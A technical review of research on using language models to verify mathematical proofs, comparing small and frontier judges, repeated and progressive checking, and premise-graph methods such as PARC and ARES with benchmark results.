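Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared the large models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open ones. The models judged proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third collection without a marking scheme or reference solution. In the first two datasets, a proof counted as correct only if it had received full marks.

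Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Consistency, the share of proofs that received the same verdict in three identical runs, was up to 25 percentage points lower for the small models than for the large ones. The small models also accepted flawed proofs more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but rejected sound proofs about as often as the large models did.

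Naik and colleagues saw judges accept flawed proofs in two common ways. Some judges repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it. Others supply a missing argument themselves instead of reporting the gap, then treat the proof as complete, which is particularly likely to hide omissions.

Naik and colleagues tested whether small models could recognise the real errors in 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each proof, using a correct proof and a marking scheme. An automated search then looked for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B, one of the small models, to the same errors. The search produced 12 prompts. GPT-OSS-120B found the described error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of these prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

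This goes further than agreement on verdicts, but language models wrote the descriptions and did the matching, and the researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions. The search kept improving the prompts until they worked on these same proofs. When 12 critiques disagree, a user without the answer key doesn't know which one is right.

One of the 12 prompts tells the judge to look only for false lemmas, by listing every lemma, claim or fact the proof states and trying to refute each with a simple counterexample. Suppose a proof claims that every tree (a connected network without loops) has an edge whose removal leaves at least a third of the points on each side. The judge could try a star, in which one central point is joined to all the others. Removing any edge cuts off a single point, so the lemma is false for a star with more than three points. The judge then rejects the proof, whatever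 else it contains.

Testing a lemma's statement directly helps the judge avoid following a bad derivation and approving it. But a false lemma is a local flaw, wrong on its own, so a step-level grader could use the same method. The prompt gives the judge nothing to find in the square-root solution, where no line is false. With this prompt, the judge accepted nearly all sound proofs in IMO-GradingBench but failed to catch many flawed ones. The prompt also directs the judge to pay special attention to lemmas about splitting trees, which suggests that the search adapted it to particular problems in the training set.

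The 12 prompts were too strict, with some rejecting up to 37% of sound proofs, so Naik and colleagues ran a second search for a set of prompts that would also accept sound proofs. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls using eight prompts, which do not include the false-lemma prompt. A general grading prompt runs five times. The other seven prompts run once each, and include checks of each step, the use of theorems, and whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

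The threshold protects sound proofs from occasional false alarms. If each call had an independent 15% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the ensemble would accept it 98% of the time, compared with 14% if a single reported flaw were enough to reject it.

But the threshold can also override a correct rejection from a prompt suited to finding the error. The prompt for comparing the proof with the problem covers missing cases and implications in the wrong direction, so it is well suited to the square-root solution. If only that prompt revealed that the solution never checks x = 1 and x = 6, the vote would be 11 to 1 and the ensemble would accept the solution.

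The ensemble improved every small model. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt 12 times did less well than the ensemble, and merging all the instructions into one prompt did about as well as the original prompt, so using varied prompts in separate calls seems to matter.

Large models still have an advantage when accepting a flawed proof would be a serious mistake. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting accepted 5%. That dataset includes the proofs used to tune the prompts, which if anything favours the ensemble. Naik and colleagues evaluated the final ensemble only on its verdicts, so its better scores don't measure how often it found the real fault.

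### Whole-proof judges and step-level graders

Mahdavi and colleagues used the same model in one of the few direct comparisons of whole-proof and step-level judging. In one setup, GPT-OSS-120B gave a single verdict on each ProofBench proof. In the other, it divided the proof into steps, judged each highlighted step in a separate call, and accepted the proof only if every step passed.

| Method | Precision | Sound proofs accepted | Verdicts correct |
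|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 73.6% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Step by step | 89.4% | 36.4% | 85.1% |

The whole-proof judge gave more correct verdicts than the step-level version because it rejected far fewer sound proofs. But the published figures imply that it accepted more of the flawed proofs, about 8% compared with about 1%.

Strictness could explain much of this difference. With the GIMO prompt, the whole-proof judge was even stricter than the step-level version, accepting only 26% of sound proofs and less than 1% of flawed ones. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't match the two methods for strictness. They also didn't classify the errors, so the whole-proof judge may have caught some that the step-level version missed, even though it caught fewer overall.

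Naik and colleagues suggest that when step-by-step checking rejects a sound proof, the judge may be objecting to an apparent local problem that the proof's overall structure resolves. Reading the whole argument would then help avoid false rejections, though this explanation does not address missed flaws.

*Hard2Verify* compares PRMs with generative verifiers on harder material. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, with expert labels on all 1,860 steps. The generative verifiers read the complete solution and write a verdict on every step. A solution passes if every step passes, and the same rule turns the experts' step labels into a label for the whole solution.

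The table shows how often selected verifiers judged steps and solutions correctly, and how often the first step they flagged in a flawed solution matched the first one the experts marked wrong. For the generative verifiers, the last column is derived from the other published scores.

| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Sound solutions passed | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located |
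|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8% | 15.3% | 90.5% | 31.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 87.1% | 28.0% | 44.4% | 81.7% | 25.6% |

The PRMs' results seem to cover only 100 of the solutions, because the other 100 were needed to set the PRMs' thresholds. Only 18 of the solutions covered were sound, so the PRMs' figures for sound solutions are rough.

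The larger PRM caught only 22% of wrong steps but rejected 78% of flawed solutions, because a single flag anywhere is enough for rejection. In nearly two thirds of those rejections, its first flag was on a different step from the experts'. The same was true of 41 of GPT-5's 148 correct rejections. Some of these flags may have been on later steps that were also wrong, and others on correct steps. Either way, the verifiers reject flawed solutions much more often than they locate the original error.

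GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B clearly beat the PRMs, but writing out their reasoning does not fully explain the gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older general model the same size as the larger PRM, also writes out its reasoning, yet it accepted more than two thirds of the flawed solutions. The average of its accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones was 61%, compared with 67% for the PRM. The best generative verifiers are newer reasoning models, and giving them more time to reason improved their results further. The benchmark also counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, which may put PRMs at a disadvantage.

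*Hard2Verify* can't show whether judging a solution as a whole catches flaws that step-wise grading misses, because both the experts' solution labels and the verifiers' solution verdicts come from judgements of steps. A flaw that isn't attributed to any step can't appear in either, but annotators do record an omitted case as a step error by marking the proof's last step wrong.

A verifier can read the complete solution and still miss such an omission. In one of the solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 splits a problem about a real number α into cases based on the integer part of α. It handles a case where the integer part is odd but ignores a branch where it is even. The experts marked the step as incomplete, but Seed-OSS-36B, a generative verifier that was given the full solution, accepted it.

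## Checking the whole proof first and then its parts

A judge that misses a flaw on one reading may find it on another, or when it concentrates on the passage that contains it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. A model checks the same proof several times, and one reported flaw is enough to reject the proof.

### The rule and its three variants

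The variants differ in how much of the proof each check examines:

- **Simple.** The model checks the whole proof n times with the same prompt.
- **Vertical.** The system cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines, and the model checks each chunk once.
- **Progressive.** The model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on for up to n rounds.

The progressive version makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks over n rounds. By default, THUNLP-MT's *pverify*, the code released with the paper, uses three rounds and chunks of at least six lines. With these settings, a 40-line proof gets one check of all 40 lines, two of 20 lines and four of 10 lines. If either half fails, the system rejects the proof and skips the quarters.

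In a chunk check, the model sees the problem and the complete proof, but the prompt tells it to look for errors only in the chunk. It has to check the chunk's reasoning, the conditions of any theorems, and any unjustified assumptions. Only the whole-proof prompt tells the model to check that the solution derives the conclusion the problem requires. Both prompts tell it to let minor, easily fixable errors pass.

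### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose one check has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 3% chance of a false alarm on a sound one. The table shows the results of eight independent checks, where a majority means at least five.

| Rule for rejecting | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check reports a flaw | 20% | 3% |
| Majority of eight report a flaw | 1% | Under 0.001% |
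| Any of eight reports a flaw | 83% | 22% |

Majority voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common. Since most checks miss the flaw, more votes make the system more likely to accept the bad proof. Under the strict rule, a flawed proof is accepted only if all eight checks miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. But a sound proof also has to pass all eight, which has a probability of 0.97⁸, or about 0.78. The rule therefore suits a judge that misses many flaws but rarely reports one in a sound proof.

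Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference on proofs from IMO-GradingBench, while the simple version of their rule kept improving as they added checks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with models that judged feedback on 366 school programming exercises. The models approved too readily, majority voting didn't correct this enough, and letting a minority veto worked better. Naik and colleagues' 12-call ensemble is more lenient, since a proof can pass despite four objections.

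### Why the checks are not independent

Some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of finding each flaw in one half of all flaws and never finds the other half. Its average detection rate is 20%, but eight checks would catch only 49% of flawed proofs, compared with 83% if every flaw had a 20% chance of being found.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. The flaws that survive the early checks are mostly ones the verifier tends to miss, so later checks help less. Flaws the verifier can never detect limit what repetition can achieve. Suppose half of all proofs are sound and always pass, and the verifier can't detect the flaws in 10% of the others. However many checks it makes, it will accept five flawed proofs for every 50 sound ones, so about 9% of the accepted proofs will be flawed.

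These blind spots can include global flaws. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) examines a wrong solution that passed five consecutive whole-proof checks in an earlier olympiad-solving system, even though the solver had admitted that the solution was incomplete. The paper concludes that in such cases the grader checks whether the lemmas are true but not whether the solution proves the overall statement.

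Using different models doesn't make the checks independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, these ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### Results on graded proofs

The main measure is balanced F1, calculated like ProcessBench's F1 but from verdicts on whole proofs. On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, three rounds of progressive checking raised GPT-5 Mini's balanced F1 from 0.768 with a single check to 0.833. The model accepted fewer correct proofs (85.0% instead of 91.7%) but rejected more flawed ones (81.6% instead of about 66%). The 66% is calculated from the single check's published F1 and acceptance rate for correct proofs.

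Some of this gain may come from strictness alone. Balanced F1 rewards similar accuracy on correct and flawed proofs, so a judge that accepts too readily can improve its score by rejecting more proofs. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with a single check under a stricter prompt, which would have been a useful control.

They compared it with repeated whole-proof checks under the same rule. The table gives scores and average token counts per proof, apparently for a 300-proof subset of the same data. Each input token counts as an eighth of an output token.

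| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | One whole-proof check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 12 whole-proof checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B | One whole-proof check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 whole-proof checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, three rounds | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

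Progressive checking costs a fifth as much as 12 whole-proof checks with GPT-5 Mini, and a little over a quarter as much with Qwen3-30B. The two methods have close scores, and each scores higher with one of the two models. Splitting the proof is therefore clearly better on cost, but the scores don't show that it finds flaws that repeated reading would miss.

The table also shows that the checks are far from independent. On the subset, GPT-5 Mini accepted 92.3% of correct proofs in a single check. If errors were independent, only 38% of correct proofs would pass all 12 checks, and balanced F1 could be no higher than 0.55 even if the model caught every flaw. The actual score was 0.87, so the model must have rejected the same proofs repeatedly. This dependence limits how many flaws repeated checks can find, but it also keeps false alarms from accumulating as fast as they would if errors were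 independent.

Huang and colleagues also tested other models and added *Hard2Verify* and a set of university-level problems whose proofs GPT-5 labelled. Strong and weak models accepted similar shares of correct proofs but differed widely in how many flawed ones they caught. Progressive checking helped nearly all the models. Weaker models tended to gain more, but the number of correct proofs they wrongly rejected also rose more.

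### Rejected proofs that graders had marked correct

A rejection counts as a mistake in these scores if the human graders gave the proof full marks. Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of such rejections from IMO-GradingBench and judged whether each objection was critical, minor or nonsense.

| Model | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
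| GPT-5 Mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

One of the proofs with a critical error depends on the claim that sufficiently large consecutive squares have no perfect powers between them. To prove this, it treats an interval's length as an upper limit on the number of integers in it, but the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 has length 0.2 and contains 3. The claim is also false, because every cube that isn't a square lies between two consecutive squares, as 27 lies between 25 and 36. GPT-5 Mini found the invalid inference, which the graders had missed.

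Another example is a global flaw. The problem is to find all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(x − f(xy)) = f(x)f(1 − y), and the proof finds five. In the case where f(2) = 0, it finds a solution that is zero at exactly the even numbers, but it never shows that the zeros must follow this pattern, so it hasn't ruled out other solutions. GPT-5 objected to the omission. Qwen3-30B's one critical finding was also about a proof that didn't meet the requirements of its problem, which called for a polynomial of degree at least 2, while the proof constructed one of degree 1.

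If the sample is typical, about half of GPT-5 Mini's apparent false rejections were justified, and progressive checking would reject less than the 15% of sound proofs reported in the benchmark results. But some of the proofs rejected by a single check may also have been mislabelled, so the review doesn't show how many of progressive checking's extra rejections were justified.

The review can also be wrong. In one problem, each student loves some of the students, possibly including themselves, and a function f takes any group of students and returns everyone loved by at least one of them. According to the proof, if f returns the same group it was given, each member must love exactly one member of that group. Qwen3-30B correctly objected, but Huang and colleagues dismissed the objection as a misunderstanding of f. If two students each love both themselves and the other, f returns the same pair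 although each student loves two people. The proof is therefore invalid as written, and the count of justified objections from Qwen3-30B may be too low.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for an eight-check version of the rule. The researchers fix the prompts, model outputs and sampling before looking at any human labels. They separately sample proofs that seven of the eight checks accept, because a single objection decides those cases. For each rejected proof, annotators record the first substantive error and its type, such as a missing hypothesis or an incomplete proof.

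Checking the objections can also reduce false alarms. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a second model judges whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if the estimated probability for its worst error reaches a set threshold. This resembles DeepSeek's meta-verification and could help a model like Qwen3-30B, whose reviewed objections were mostly judged to be nonsense. But the second model can dismiss a valid objection, as the human reviewers did in the problem about students.

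### Solving competition problems

Huang and colleagues also used the method to guide a solver that writes a proof, receives the reported errors and revises it. They tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six problems of IMO 2025 and graded the final proofs by hand.

| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without verification | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision with 12 whole-proof checks | 17 | 1,310,000 |
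| Revision with progressive checks, four rounds | 22 | 985,000 |

Four points of the five-point difference between the two verification methods came from problem 1, and the other point came from problem 3. With only one set of scores for each method, this difference could easily be due to chance. Verification also didn't help on problem 5, where the single attempt earned six points and the two revised proofs earned four each.

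The second test used MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 difficult problems with known final answers. The researchers ran each setting three times with models from the Gemini 3 series. Accuracy improved over successive revisions with both kinds of checking, and progressive checking used fewer tokens for similar results. Sometimes the solver changed a correct solution into a wrong one. The researchers scored only the final answers, not the arguments.

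### What splitting a proof adds

The vertical version checks each line only once and never checks the proof as a whole. With small enough chunks, it still found more errors than a single whole-proof check, though the benefit varied between datasets. The prompt limits each check to the errors in one chunk, so many of the errors that a single whole-proof check misses are probably local. The model can recognise a bad inference when directed to it but overlooks it in a long argument.

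Checking a chunk can reveal a local error that the model missed while reading the whole proof, and reading the whole proof can reveal that it establishes the wrong conclusion, which the chunk prompt doesn't tell the model to look for. The division isn't strict, because the model still has access to the full proof when it checks a chunk. GPT-5 evidently found the omission in the functional equation proof during a chunk check, since its objection refers to "the chunk".

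Huang and colleagues did not sort the errors by the scale at which the model caught them. Their normal procedure couldn't fully show which flaws each kind of check finds, because a proof that fails the whole-proof check never reaches the chunk checks. A researcher could find this out, and measure how much the checks overlap, by running all seven on every flawed proof and having mathematicians classify the errors as local or global.

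*QED* (2026) checks a proof's completeness, citations and overall structure first, and goes through the individual steps only if those checks pass. *Stellar Colosseum* reviews the parts before the whole, and rejects the assembled proof if it finds one concrete fatal defect. When the defect lies between two sections, the review identifies both. If the checks are the same and any failure leads to rejection, their order affects how much checking is needed but not the verdict.

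*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* argues that reading a proof more times or splitting it into smaller chunks does not make explicit what the proof has to establish. Its verifier first lists obligations, such as the necessary cases and the conditions of each theorem, then checks whether the proof meets them. For the square-root problem, the list could include checking both candidates, which the proof failed to do. On the first 50 proofs of an IMO-GradingBench sample, this approach raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four proofs. On the full sample of 300, the progressive method was still the most accurate, at 90%.

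## Checking each step against the premises it uses

Splitting an argument into chunks of neighbouring lines can separate a step from its premises. Line 30 of a proof may depend on line 4 but not on line 29. A dependency graph has a node for each step and an arrow to it from each of its premises. A verifier can use the graph to check a step against its premises alone, and to find every later step that relies on a faulty one.

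### Extracting the premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PARC, which defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. "Minimal" means that removing any one premise would leave a checker unable to verify the step.

They tried two ways of having a language model find these premises. In the aggregative method, the model gets the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic method, it decides separately for each earlier step whether that step is a premise. A ten-step solution takes about ten calls with the aggregative method and 45 with the dyadic one.

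The extra calls didn't improve results overall. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, the dyadic method raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of true premises it found) from 93.7% to 99.0%, but lowered its precision (the share of listed steps that were premises) from 89.4% to 75.3%. The model often listed steps that supported the new one only indirectly.

On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4o identified premises with 69.4% precision and 89.8% recall using the aggregative method. Llama-3.1-70B had similar precision but 96.8% recall, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini found only 69.3% of the premises.

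These models date from 2024, and newer ones are very good at part of the task. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested models on factual questions that require combining two to four facts. Given the steps and asked only for the arrows, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.994 and GPT-5 reached 0.986, compared with 0.899 for Llama-3.1-70B. When the models had to write the steps as well, Claude recovered 89% of the reference arrows and GPT-5 81%. Claude's figure fell to 81% on the four-fact questions, which still take far fewer steps than most proofs.

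### PARC's three checks

Suppose a shop sells 12 pens at 3 dollars each and 5 notebooks at 4 dollars each, and the problem asks for the average price per item. A solver writes:

1. The pens bring in 12 × 3 = 36 dollars.
2. The notebooks bring in 5 × 4 = 25 dollars.
3. The total is 36 + 25 = 61 dollars.
4. The shop sold 12 + 5 = 17 items.
5. The average price is 61/17, or about 3.59 dollars.

PARC applies three checks:

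- **Calculation.** The model reads each step by itself, without the question, and looks for wrong arithmetic or algebra. Step 2 fails.
- **Consistency with the premises.** The model reads the question, the step and its premises, and judges whether the step follows. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct, so step 3 passes.
- **Graph traversal.** A program follows the arrows and looks for accumulation errors, which are steps that pass the other two checks but rest on at least one faulty premise. It marks steps 3 and 5.

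Step 4 remains correct because it relies only on the question. ProcessBench would label step 2 as the first error and leave the later steps unlabelled, so the graph shows more about which parts of the solution can be kept.

### Results on PERL

To test PARC, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, of which 203 reach the right answer and 214 a wrong one. The other 190 are altered copies of correct solutions, in which GPT-4o introduced an error and adjusted the later steps to match. The reasoning model o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five. About half of the faulty steps, 741 of 1,505, are accumulation errors.

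The baseline model read the question and all the earlier steps, then labelled the current step as correct, faulty in itself or an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues report that PARC improved the accuracy of these labels by 6 to 16 percentage points. For individual models and datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 17 points to a loss of 5. The 5-point loss occurred when Llama-3.1-8B checked MATH solutions.

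The table shows how often two models labelled each type of step correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Type of step | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, PARC | Llama-3.1-70B, all earlier steps | Llama-3.1-70B, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Faulty in itself | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Accumulation error | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

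PARC's largest gains are on accumulation errors, but those gains don't mean that it caught more flawed solutions. Every accumulation error traces back to a step that is faulty in itself, and a grader that finds that step already has a reason to reject the solution. The gains of 7 and 14 points on these original faults are more relevant.

Even those gains may not come from limiting the model to the premises. The baseline calls the model once per step, with instructions to focus only on whether the current step is valid and to mark it correct unless it finds a specific error, while PARC has separate prompts for calculation and consistency. Using PARC's prompts with the full solution would show how much the premise links contribute.

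PARC also tends to reject sound steps more often. On MATH solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's labelling accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. One wrongly rejected step can lead to more labelling mistakes, because the traversal marks every step that depends on it as an accumulation error.

The models did better on planted errors than on real ones. With PARC, GPT-4o correctly labelled 86.7% of the steps in the altered GSM8K solutions, compared with 65.2% in the solutions Llama got wrong. Benchmarks with planted flaws, such as PRMBench, may therefore overstate how well verifiers work on ordinary mistakes.

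*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that uses PARC's premise extraction to help people inspect long reasoning traces. It checks factual claims by searching the web. For logical errors, it translates each step and its premises into formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical constraints can all be true. The researchers tested it with GPT-5 on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it found 80% of the errors in a trace, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors, compared with 43% for the simple prompt, and its F1 was 0.386, compared with 0.470 for the simple prompt. Chen and colleagues wanted the system to flag too much rather than too little, since a person reviews the results, so its higher recall could come from strictness rather than from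 the premise graph.

### Estimating soundness when the premises are uncertain

PARC treats each earlier step as either right or wrong, but a verifier's judgment is often uncertain. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that allows for this uncertainty.

ARES divides a solution into base claims C₁, …, Cₙ, which are the given facts, and derived claims. An entailment model E(P, H) returns the probability that the premises P entail the claim H. In most of the experiments, this was a language model that chose one of seven labels from "Very Likely" to "Very Unlikely", which ARES converted to numbers from 1 to 0. The score of the k-th derived claim is

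τₖ = Σ Pr(α) · E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ),

where the sum covers every combination α of earlier claims that could be included or left out, and C(α) is the set of claims included. Each derived claim joins the set with a probability equal to its entailment by the claims already there.

With 20 earlier claims, there are more than a million combinations, so ARES estimates the score by sampling. It goes through the solution many times. In each run, the entailment model assigns a probability to the first derived claim, and ARES includes the claim with that probability. The model then evaluates the next claim using only the claims included in that run, and so on to the end. A claim's score is the average of its entailment probabilities over all the runs.

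You et al. prove that log(2m/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate all m scores to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten derived claims and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 265 runs. ARES reuses the entailment model's answer when the same premises and claim come up again, so in practice it needed 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples. The guarantee covers sampling error but not mistakes by the entailment model.

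Suppose each step in a ten-step chain has a 95% chance of following if the previous step is included as a premise, and no chance otherwise. The first step scores 0.95, the second 0.95² ≈ 0.90, the fifth 0.77 and the tenth 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A grader that assumes all the earlier steps are right would give every step 0.95.

Multiplying those ten scores of 0.95 also gives 0.60, so on a simple chain ARES's final score equals the product. The two differ when the argument branches. If step 10 relied only on step 1, ARES would give it 0.90, but the product would still be 0.60. If a conclusion follows from either of two independent claims that are each 60% likely, ARES gives it 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, while the product is 0.36. PARC's minimal set would contain only one of the two claims. If that claim were false, PARC would mark the conclusion as an accumulation error even if the other claim were sound.

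### ARES on four benchmarks

You et al. tested ARES on parts of PRMBench and of DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning traces. They also built two datasets in which errors spread. ClaimTrees contains artificial proofs made from rules such as "from AZ, derive DG". They left out one rule, which makes the step that uses it and every later step unsound. For CaptainCookRecipes, they did the same with cooking instructions by leaving out an ingredient.

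The experiments compared ARES with a judge that reads the whole solution and scores every step, with four existing methods that compare claims in pairs, and with simpler uses of the entailment model. One of these simpler uses checks each claim against all earlier claims, and another checks it against the base claims only. The table gives the F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over sound and unsound steps.

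| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| Judge that reads the whole solution | 0.643 | 0.381 | 0.628 | 0.530 |
| All earlier claims | 0.596 | 0.699 | 0.491 | 0.428 |
| Base claims only | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.619 | 0.589 |
| Best pairwise method | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.513 | 0.483 |

ARES leads by a wide margin on ClaimTrees and a small one on the recipes. It is level with the judge on PRMBench and with the check against all earlier claims on DeltaBench. With the small model Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees.

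ARES's lead on ClaimTrees comes from propagated errors. In proofs with 50 steps, ARES scored almost 0.9, while the judge scored 0.385 and the check against all earlier claims scored 0.340. When the researchers inserted false steps that no later step relied on, all three methods scored above 0.96.

As with PARC, a method that marks more propagated errors doesn't necessarily reject more flawed solutions. In one ClaimTrees example, claim 7 derives SG using a nonexistent rule, and claim 8 correctly applies a real rule to SG. The judge rejects claim 7 and accepts claim 8. ARES rejects both, but rejecting claim 7 is enough to reject the proof.

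You et al. had each method choose between an original PRMBench solution and its altered copy. Using only the last step's score, ARES chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the simpler check against all earlier claims. Using the average of all step scores, the simpler check chose the original 79% of the time and ARES 73%, a difference within the margin of error. ARES is therefore most useful when the whole solution has to be judged by the last step's score.

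The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM also served as the entailment model. On PRMBench, it scored 0.749 by itself and 0.736 within ARES. On ten-step ClaimTrees, its score rose from 0.594 by itself to 0.733 within ARES. It reached 0.715 when it judged each claim against all the earlier ones, so allowing for uncertain premises accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

### Global flaws in a dependency graph

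Accumulation errors start with a local fault. A dependency graph could also expose some flaws that have no obvious local fault, but PARC and ARES don't build the kind of graph needed for this.

Circular support appears as a loop in a general dependency graph, and a program can find it exactly, as in the tests with planted cycles. PARC and ARES can't represent a loop because they allow only earlier steps as premises. Suppose line 3 states lemma A based on lemma B, and line 9 proves lemma B from lemma A. PARC can't record line 9 as a premise of line 3. Its consistency check should reject line 3 as unsupported, but if the grader accepts that line, no later check will detect the loop.

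A graph can show that a proof never uses one of the problem's conditions, provided each condition has its own node. For example, a proof that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum might never use the fact that the interval is closed. The statement is false for open intervals, so the proof must contain a mistake. PARC treats the whole question as one node, so it would not show the omission. An unused condition suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, since some problems state more conditions than a proof needs.

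Adding a node for the goal would show whether the argument reaches it. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, a proof that there are infinitely many primes leaves the goal unsupported. For √(x + 3) = x − 3, the goal "the solutions are exactly 1 and 6" requires two premises: every solution is 1 or 6, and both numbers are solutions. The second is unsupported because the solver never checked the candidates. But someone first has to recognise that the goal needs this premise and add it to the graph. PARC would probably approve all five lines of the original solution, because each follows from the one before.

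People can sometimes spot such gaps by looking at the graph. One participant in the ReasonDiag study examined a trace about which New York Yankees player had the most walks in 1977. In the graph, a list of candidate players had no connection to the final answer, and the branch about one of them, Roy White, ended before the solving model had compared him with the others. The participant had to read the text to understand why that mattered.

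An omitted case has no node to check. If the proof about n² + n stops after dealing with even n, every step has adequate premises. If it adds "hence for every integer", PARC may help, because its consistency check compares that claim with its single premise, which covers only even numbers. The instructions for labelling PERL include a category for missing concluding steps, but none of PARC's three checks tests for them.

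Checking a step against only its minimal premises can also miss a contradiction. Suppose step 3 establishes that n is even, step 29 wrongly concludes that n is odd, and step 30 writes n = 2k + 1. The only premise of step 30 is step 29, so the model checking step 30 isn't given step 3. PARC has to find the error in step 29, where step 3 may be missing from the premises too. ARES would usually avoid this problem because it keeps every claim included so far, whether or not the next step needs it.

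Temporary assumptions are harder for ARES to handle. "Suppose n is odd" doesn't follow from anything earlier in a proof, so an entailment model that applied the definition literally would reject it. ARES would then leave it out, and the rest of that case would lose its support.

### When the graph misses a premise

A missed premise can cause PARC to reject a sound step or accept a faulty one. In the shop problem, suppose the model fails to list step 2 as a premise of step 3. It then has to judge 36 + 25 = 61 without knowing where the 25 came from, and may reject the step as unsupported. Or it may accept the step because the sum is right, in which case the traversal finds no faulty premise and marks steps 3 and 5 as correct.

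Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because an extra premise doesn't prevent the model from verifying a step. But an extra premise can cause the traversal to mislabel a correct step. If the model wrongly listed step 2 as a premise of step 4, the correct count of 17 items would be labeled an accumulation error. About three in ten of the premises GPT-4o listed for MATH solutions were unnecessary.

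Most graphs are probably missing at least one premise. The solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues converted into graphs have about 11 premise links on average. If a model found each link independently with a probability of 89.8%, as GPT-4o's recall on MATH suggests, it would find all 11 only 31% of the time. With Llama-3.1-70B's recall of 96.8%, the figure would be 70%.

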